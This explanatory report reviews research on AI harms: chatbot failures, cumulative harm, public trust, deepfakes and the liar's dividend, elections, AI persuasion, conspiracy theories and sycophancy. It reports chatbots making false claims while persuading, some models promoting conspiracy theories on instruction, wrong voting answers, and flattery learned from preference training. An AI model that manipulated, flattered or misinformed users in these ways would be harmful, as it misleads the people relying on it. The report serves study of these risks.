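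Yearly totals also hide changes within each year. By the paper's figures, the chatbots failed in about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 (0.15% of 34 million users, multiplied by a 60% failure rate). The weekly figure was probably close to 150,000 by July 2025, but it was about 29,000 in December 2025 because the failure rate had fallen to 8%. The yearly total rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, although the weekly figure ended the period about where it started.

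Mengesha and colleagues then ask how sure they can be of the direction of change. They call a harm "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling, and "escalating" if exposure is rising or steady and harm per exposure is rising. They treat each of their four estimates as uncertain, assuming that the true harm in each year is probably within a factor of two of their estimate and the true exposure within a factor of 1.5. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times and calculates

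$$\ln\frac{H_2}{H_1} - \ln\frac{E_2}{E_1},$$

where $H$ is harm, $E$ is exposure, and 1 and 2 stand for 2024 and 2025. A negative result means that harm per conversation fell.

With these inputs, the result is clearly negative in about 82% of draws and clearly positive in about 14%. The method then moves some of the weight to a third label, "unclassifiable", because the draws disagree. The final weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgments, so the decimal places mean little. Mitigating is still clearly the best guess, though it is far from certain.

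The same method gives a much firmer answer for accidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that reported incidents involving automated vehicles fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, which is 0.58 of the earlier level. The improvement is almost the same as for the chatbots, but the weight on "mitigating" is 91%. This is mainly because companies have to report these crashes to NHTSA, so the researchers allowed for an error of only about 10% in the number of incidents. They could not classify the trend at all for AI-assisted cyberattacks on financial companies, wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, or deepfake investment scams.

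### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Counting failed responses can detect a harm only if some individual responses fail. Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that a series of acceptable responses can also do harm. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rules, so a reviewer who checked every answer separately would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot keeps confirming the same view and learns which explanations the person likes, until the person finds it hard to consider other explanations.

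Most safety tests check answers in roughly this way. Li and colleagues give three reasons why harm of this kind gets too little attention. First, it is hard to see. A dangerous answer can be copied and shown to others, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no such evidence. Second, its cause is hard to establish. Someone who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may be using it because they are isolated. Third, it is hard to measure. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few.

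Li and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from social media. In one study they cite, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online later expressed more of it. In another, social media use was associated with feeling better for some teenagers and worse for others. Li and colleagues don't treat this as proof that chatbots have similar effects, and they describe their example as a possibility to test.

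The danger of this argument is that almost any change in a person could be called a hidden harm, even though people often ask for advice because they want to change. To address this, Li and colleagues say researchers should name the bad outcome they are looking for and then test whether AI use leads to it. They suggest long simulated conversations that vary how often a topic comes up, whether the chatbot remembers earlier sessions and whether the user disagrees. Such tests can show that a chatbot grows more certain or more flattering over time, but claims about harm to people need studies of people, because simulated users can't be harmed.

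### Other ways to measure slow harm

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Changes across a whole population, including people who don't use AI | Whether AI caused them |
| Randomised trials | Whether a particular use of AI affects the people taking part | Effects that take years or reach everyone in society |
| Natural experiments | Effects of a real change in access to a technology | Much, if everyone gained access at once |
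| Usage logs | How often a type of conversation occurs | What happened to the user afterwards |
| Inequality indices | How unevenly a harm is spread | How large the harm is, or its cause |

Repeated surveys can detect changes that no incident report would mention. Malwarebytes, for example, found a rise in the share of people who said they could no longer tell what is real. But that rise could come from better fakes, news stories about fakes or a change in who answered. Interviewing the same people each year removes the last explanation and lets researchers see whether people change after they start using chatbots. Even then, something else, such as losing a job, could both increase chatbot use and lower well-being.

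Randomised trials deal with that problem by assigning people to groups at random. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. Because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, the second finding could mean that heavy use is harmful, or that people who are struggling use chatbots more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

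A trial with a control group that avoids chatbots could measure the harm to the people taking part, but it would miss much of the harm to society. If deepfakes make everyone doubt genuine videos, people in the control group will doubt them too, and a comparison of the two groups may show no difference.

Natural experiments can sometimes capture these wider effects. Facebook opened to US colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. ChatGPT became available to most of the world on the same day in November 2022, so there is no similar staggered rollout to study. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks in 2023, but that is a short time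 for a slow harm to fade, and many people could get around the block.

Usage logs are the best source on exposure. OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes from its own data on users' conversations, and an outside survey could not easily have produced it. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms too private or diffuse for people to report have to be measured with this kind of data or with surveys of how common they are. But companies decide what to publish and can change their definitions from year to year. Looking for harmful patterns also means keeping and analysing people's most private conversations, which Li and colleagues warn could itself become harmful.

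Logs are more useful when combined with trials. If a trial measures how much a type of conversation changes the rate of harm, and logs record how many such conversations take place, multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of net harm. The estimate will be wrong if the people in the trial differ from ordinary users, or if the effect after a year differs from the effect after a month.

None of these methods shows by itself how unevenly a harm is spread. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. The same calculation works for harm. If 100 people each lose $10, the index is 0, and if one of them loses $1,000 and the others lose nothing, it is 0.99. The total loss is $1,000 in both cases, so readers need the index as well as the total.

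Giudici and colleagues apply indices of this kind to the MIT tracker, but use them to measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the five severity levels for each type of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm ranks highest, with 0.461 on one of their two main indices, because nearly every incident in the tracker did negligible environmental damage. If every incident had the lowest severity on all three ratings, the index would be 0.462. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page listed only one incident whose direct environmental damage was more than negligible.

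It would be a mistake to use high values to decide which slow harms deserve closer attention. Giudici and colleagues suggest that high values may help to identify harms that do, though they warn that these values don't mean greater severity or more people affected. The tracker has no severity ratings for individual victims, so its data can't show who bears a harm, and a type of harm that journalists rarely report will look negligible however many people it affects.

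## Is AI eroding public trust?

Loss of trust is one of the few slow harms with a long record from before AI could have caused it, because pollsters have asked about trust for decades. Most of the evidence comes from the US, where nearly all of the decline in trust in news media, government and other people happened before generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video) reached a mass public in late 2022. AI may still be reducing trust, but the evidence for that comes from experiments on parts of the problem, because the long-run surveys show no obvious break at that point.

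### Trust in AI and AI companies

Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago, but they are no more willing to trust the companies behind it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a poll of 1,036 that summer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is based on research with Bentley University. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). The table shows the US results from all four sources.

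| Pollster | What people rated | Answers that count as trust | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | "A great deal" or "quite a bit" | 8% (2024) | 8% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | "A great deal" or "quite a bit" | 7% (2024) | 5% (2026) |
| Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | "A lot" or "some" | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
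| Edelman | Trust in AI as a technology | Top four points on a nine-point scale | 30% (2023) | 32% (2025) |
| AP-NORC | Confidence that information from AI is "reliable and factual" | "Extremely" or "very" confident | 5% (2024) | 9% (2026) |

Reported levels of trust depend heavily on survey wording. Gallup's figure for businesses is more than three times Pew's figure for companies, mostly because Gallup counts people who answered "some". Pew's figure would rise to 33% if it included the 25% who gave that answer.

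Changes over time are more informative. The four-point drop that Gallup found ended two years of improvement, though trust is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Trust fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this, because younger adults use chatbots more than older adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

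Party politics explains much of the change in how confident Americans are that their government can regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Trust also varies by regulator. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China.

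Trust in AI-generated information may be rising from a very low level. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in it fell from 64% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, according to AP-NORC, a change too large to be sampling error. But Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% thought they could trust such information only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as a year earlier. Only 20% told AP-NORC that it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate, so few people can judge whether it deserves more confidence.

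The US is also unusual because Edelman found no clear rise in trust in AI there between late 2023 and late 2025. The two-point increase was within the margin of error. Over the same period, trust rose by 10 points in the UK, to 36%, by 6 in Germany, to 39%, by 14 in Brazil, to 67%, and by 9 in China, to 87%. Trust in technology companies in general, however, fell 3 points worldwide in Edelman's next annual survey (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*).

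### News media, government and other people

In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reports a share of 53% in 1997. Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* reports 32% in 2016 and 34% in 2022, a couple of months before ChatGPT's release. The share then dropped to 28% in 2025 and rose to 33% in 2026.

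Trust in U.S. media fell by 42 points, from about 70% in the 1970s to its low point in 2025. Thirty-six of those points, or 86%, came before ChatGPT's release. Trust partly recovered in 2026, which reduces the total fall to 37 points, of which 36 still came before ChatGPT. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the recovery mainly to a sharp increase among Republicans. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that trust among Democrats fell from 76% in 2018 to 50% in 2026. It's hard to see how AI could have caused a sudden recovery among supporters of one party.

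Trust in government has followed a similar path. In 1958, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. About 20% did in 2022, and about 17% in 2025. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) found that average confidence in national institutions had been below 30% for five years in a row, so the slump had already begun by the summer of 2022.

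Trust in official information has fallen recently, but politics is a more likely cause than AI. Between 2024 and 2026, AP-NORC found declines on all ten topics it asked about in both years. For example, the share of people with a lot of trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment dropped from 25% to 15%. In August 2025, after a weak jobs report, President Trump fired the head of the agency that publishes those statistics. The share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies say about the government fell by 30 points, while the share of Republicans rose by 22 points.

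Social trust has also been declining for a long time. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A large Pew survey in 2023 and 2024 also found 34%, so trust did not fall further in the first year or so of widespread chatbot use.

There is little sign of a general collapse in public trust outside the US. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) combines trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations into one index, which rose from 56 to 57 across 28 countries between 2025 and 2026 and stayed at 47 in the US. Trust in employers may be more of a concern. Edelman (2026) reports that it fell 5 points after August 2024, to 74%, and that the introduction of AI was the most common major change employees had been through at work. But many of them had also been through layoffs, mergers or changes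 of strategy, and the survey can't separate their effects.

These figures make it very unlikely that AI caused most of the decline. They can't rule out a small effect, because a two-point fall is hard to detect in a poll of 1,000 people, and there is no similar country without AI for comparison.

They also don't measure doubt about recordings, which rose sharply in the Malwarebytes survey but doesn't seem to have spread to information in general. The share of Americans who told AP-NORC that it was difficult to know whether information was true fell from 47% in 2019 to 28% in 2024, and was 28% again in 2026. People may rely less on pictures. In response to another question, 29% said that seeing a photograph or video would make them very likely to consider something factual, compared with 60% for information based on data.

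### What fakes do to belief

The most obvious danger is that people believe a fake. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2025) tested this on 5,750 Americans by showing them invented scandals about a real politician as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Up to half of the participants believed the deepfake, but the audio and text versions were about equally convincing. If this holds outside the experiment, AI video does most of its damage by making convincing lies easier to produce rather than more believable.

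Labelling a fake may not stop it from influencing people. In three experiments, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing (*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*). A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many people still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

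Fakes can also make people doubt things without fooling them. The best-known early evidence comes from *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020). They randomly assigned 2,005 people in the UK to watch one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two were short clips that didn't reveal the fake. The third was the full video, which reveals that an actor is supplying the voice. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever made the insulting remark.

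Only about 16% of participants were deceived, and the short clips deceived no more people than the full video. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a short clip weren't sure whether Obama had said it, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less. This last result is weaker because Vaccari and Chadwick could randomly assign the videos but not the uncertainty, so people who already distrusted social media may have been more likely to feel unsure about the clip.

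Warning people about AI-generated content can also make them doubt real content. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) told people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate if they were labelled "AI-generated", even when the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

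Some of this doubt is reasonable. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe, and a video of the bribe then appears. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{video})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{video})}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{video}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{video}\mid\text{innocent})}.$$

Suppose a video like this surfaces for 20% of guilty politicians and, because forgery is hard, for only 0.1% of innocent ones. The video then raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 96%. If easier forgery increases the 0.1% to 5%, the same video raises the probability to only 31%. The voter reasons well in both cases, but in the second, a genuine video has lost most of its value as evidence.

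One way to get that value back is to rely on sources with a reputation to protect. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen (2025) tested this with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They showed a random group of readers how difficult it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. The readers became more worried about misinformation, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, a small amount. Yet they visited its website and app 2.5% more often, and subscribers among them cancelled about a third less often over the next five months.

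Trust measured by surveys can fall even as people use reliable news more. Campante and colleagues argue that a trustworthy source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even if readers trust it a little less than before. But their participants already read a serious newspaper, and someone who gets all their news from short videos may react by trusting nothing.

### The liar's dividend

In the bribe example, the guilty politician benefits from other people's forgeries without doing anything, and can benefit more by calling the video a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that it would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so campaigns to educate people about fakes could increase it.

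Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one type of response, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician urged supporters to rally against opponents.

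Both types of false claim raised support for the politician, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but did little against video, and they did not lower general trust in the media. The video result suggests that the liar's dividend had little to do with deepfakes at the time, but most people who rely on this study to argue that the dividend is real leave that result out.

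Denials may work better against video now than they did in the Schiff experiments, which ended before most people had seen a convincing AI-made video. A denial should be more believable once viewers know how easy video is to fake. Politicians have begun to try it. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there. In September 2025, he said that a video of objects being thrown from a White House window was probably AI, after his own press office had treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. Neither case shows that the denial won him any support, so the most useful next step would be to repeat the experiments with today's audience.

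### Did AI disrupt elections?

Many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the many elections held in 2024. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that such fears were overblown. Their main point is that misinformation is limited by demand, not supply. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, and most of their readers were a small group who went looking for them. AI can increase the supply enormously without increasing the demand. Forgers also don't need better tools, because a real photograph with a false caption often works well enough.

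Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found 16 AI-generated fakes that went viral during the 2024 UK general election and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections, with no sign that any of them changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide and found that half had no deceptive purpose. For example, some candidates used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections in 2024, though Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure.

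This is good evidence against the claim that deepfakes decided elections in 2024, but weaker evidence about trust. Counting viral fakes has much the same problem as counting incidents, because it misses fakes that spread in private messages and any doubt people feel about genuine material. AI tools have also improved a great deal since 2024. Simon and Altay allowed for this in the title of their 2025 review, *Don't Panic (Yet)*.

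The 2026 US midterms are a more recent test. Early in the campaign, in October 2025, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, speaking. The words were a real quotation he had given to a reporter, but viewers who missed the small label saying the video was AI-generated would have thought they were watching him say them.

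By several measures, voters found the information around the 2026 elections harder to deal with. AP-NORC found that 43% had trouble working out whether candidates were telling the truth, and the share who found it easy fell from 36% in 2024 to 25% in 2026. Deepfakes could have contributed to that decline, but they are unlikely to explain why the share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell, from 71% to 63%. A simpler explanation for part of both declines is that midterms get less attention than presidential elections.

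Few people set out to ask AI about the election. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an earlier poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). These figures understate exposure, because an internet search is the most common way to check election news and, according to Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.

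The clearest problem in the midterms was chatbots giving voters inaccurate information, rather than forgery. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

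As a rough estimate, if 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote and 14% of the answers were wrong, about 1.7% of adults, or some 4.5 million people, got a wrong answer. The true number could be lower because most people use ChatGPT, which did better than average, or higher because many people ask more than one question. Most people who got a wrong answer probably voted anyway. Nobody measured how often people get the same facts wrong from websites, friends or campaign leaflets, so the estimate doesn't show the net harm.

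So Simon and Altay look right that the fear of deepfakes ran ahead of the evidence. But their argument about supply and demand concerns false stories that people have to seek out and believe. It says much less about mistakes in ordinary answers from a tool that people chose because they wanted the truth. (Whether chatbots can also change people's political opinions is a separate question, and the evidence on persuasion is much stronger.)

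### Why trust matters in practice

Low trust can lead to deaths if it makes people ignore good advice, though a fall in trust may sound like a milder harm than a car crash. The most widely cited evidence is an analysis of 177 countries and territories by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), published in the *Lancet*. They examined why some countries had so many more infections than others between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as population density, then looked for features of countries associated with lower rates.

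Official ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic predicted almost nothing, while trust was a much better predictor. Countries where more people trusted the government or each other had fewer infections. Among the middle- and high-income countries with enough data, they also had higher vaccination rates. If the link were causal, infections worldwide would have been an estimated 13% or so lower if trust in government everywhere had been at least as high as in Denmark, and about 40% lower if trust in other people had been.

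Trust itself may not explain all of the difference in infections. People tend to trust competent, honest governments, and such governments probably handle a pandemic better whatever their citizens think of them. The study found that less corrupt countries also had fewer infections, which fits that explanation. Rich, equal societies tend to have more trust, but they also tend to have better sick pay and less crowded housing. The measurements are also uncertain, because many countries tested so few people that the researchers had to estimate infections with a model, and people in a dictatorship may not tell a pollster what they think of the government.

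Comparisons within countries avoid some of these problems, because regions of the same country share a national government. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov (2020) used phone location data to compare European regions in March 2020. After lockdowns began, people cut non-essential trips more in regions where trust in politicians was higher. The regions also differ in income and kinds of jobs, so this isn't proof either, but it makes it more likely that trust has some effect on whether people follow health advice.

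Even if the whole association were causal, the *Lancet* estimates are for raising trust to Denmark's level in every country below it, an enormous change for many of them. No study has found that AI lowers trust by close to that much. The larger estimate is also for trust in other people, and evidence of AI's effect on that kind of trust is the thinnest. Users of video apps already wonder whether other commenters are human, but researchers don't yet know whether this makes them less trusting of neighbours and strangers on the street.

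## How well can AI manipulate people?

Talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes can shift people's answers to a political question by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. In experiments, that is more than campaign advertisements or skilled human persuaders achieve. But in these experiments, researchers paid people to take part and told the chatbots to persuade them. The results don't show how much manipulation happens in ordinary life, and there is much less evidence on that.

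### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives people evidence and arguments to weigh for themselves. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes a democratic ideal in which people change their minds only because of the "unforced force of the better argument". Manipulation gets around a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a fear. A chatbot that invents the cost of a policy is manipulating a voter, even if persuading them with the real cost would have changed their opinion by the same amount.

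The size of the change therefore doesn't show which of the two happened. We also need to know whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether people could tell. If good evidence changed their minds, the conversation helped them.

### More facts, less accuracy

The largest of the experiments is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points.

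In this experiment, giving the models personal information about the user raised the effect by only about 0.4 points, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The number of factual claims mattered much more. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

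Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings were close to those of human professionals, judged 81% of the models' 466,769 claims to be accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination made 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of about six claims, with 16% wrong.

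The false claims don't seem to be what changed people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth. He explains the false claims by saying that a chatbot that needs a great many facts will run out of good ones. A campaign could therefore deceive voters unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

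This pattern may not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same instruction to present facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its effect from about 17 points to 13.

### Voters, debaters and donors

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people during election campaigns to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 people took part in the US and, according to Scientific American, about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The conversations moved preferences by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the US and by about 10 points in the other two countries. The effect was probably smaller in the US because most voters already had firm opinions about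 Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

The models also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". If so, a chatbot could mislead one party's voters more than another's without anyone intending it.

Chatbots also persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did in experiments by Chen and colleagues, which had 19,145 participants. A conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

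In one experiment, AI was more persuasive than people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, gave them weeks to prepare and offered cash prizes for doing well. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while AI shifted them by 12.9. Even after practising against the same AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, the debaters trailed it by about 4 points.

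The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI won mainly because it could produce so much material so quickly. People also had very little ability to tell whether the claims were true. A chatbot or debater that made more false claims was barely more likely to strike people as dishonest, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

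AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In the same project, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

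Instructing the AI to use facts about the issue ranked first of eight strategies for changing opinions but last for getting people to sign a petition. AI's effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its own supporters to act without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this.

### How long it lasts, and who would listen

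| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| UK policy issues, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Election candidates, 2025 (Lin and colleagues) | Up to about 4 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
| UK policy issues, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
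| Charity donations, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21 pence out of £1 | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off within months. But what remains after ten months is evidence of persuasion, because people who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to keep doing so. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then.

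The participants were also easier to reach than most voters because they had agreed to take part in paid surveys. In the election experiments, they even knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A typical conversation in the 2026 study of debaters lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long with a campaign's chatbot outside a survey.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk with its chatbot, and 4% of those voters switch from the opponent. The campaign gains 0.08% of all votes, and its margin grows by 0.16 percentage points. That wouldn't change the result of most elections, but it would change a few close ones, as Vargiu and Nai point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million.

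AI could also be more persuasive in everyday use than the experiments suggest. People who use a chatbot every day may hear the same slant hundreds of times from a source they trust, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate. But people can also lose that trust. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued less effectively for economists' consensus views when people had reason to think it was politically biased.

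No study has shown that persuasion by chatbots changed the result of an election. To estimate net harm, researchers would also need to know what the conversations replaced. A chatbot that gets 16% of its claims wrong could leave voters better informed if it replaces misleading advertisements, but worse informed if it replaces a good newspaper.

### Conspiracy theories

The best evidence that persuasive AI can help people comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then answered each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, which makes the effect more durable than those in the political experiments. In *Reducing belief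 in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard version had similar effects, so its safeguards made little difference.

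After the chatbot had misled people, a second conversation correcting its false claims brought their belief in the conspiracy theories below its starting level. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the amount it could raise belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while it remained about as good at arguing against the theories. GPT-5.2, a newer model, usually refused to promote them and argued against them instead, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

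The remaining 4.6 points show why fact-checking alone can't rule out manipulation. A chatbot can mislead with true statements, for example by listing real coincidences and leaving out their ordinary explanation. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately might find nothing to correct.

In the first experiment, people also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the theories. Their trust in AI rose more after talking to the chatbot that promoted them. People can't be relied on to give low ratings to a chatbot that misleads them, which is a problem when companies use those ratings to train it.

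### Why chatbots flatter people

Sycophancy can be a by-product of how companies train chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually refine it with human feedback. In a common method, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users even when they are wrong.

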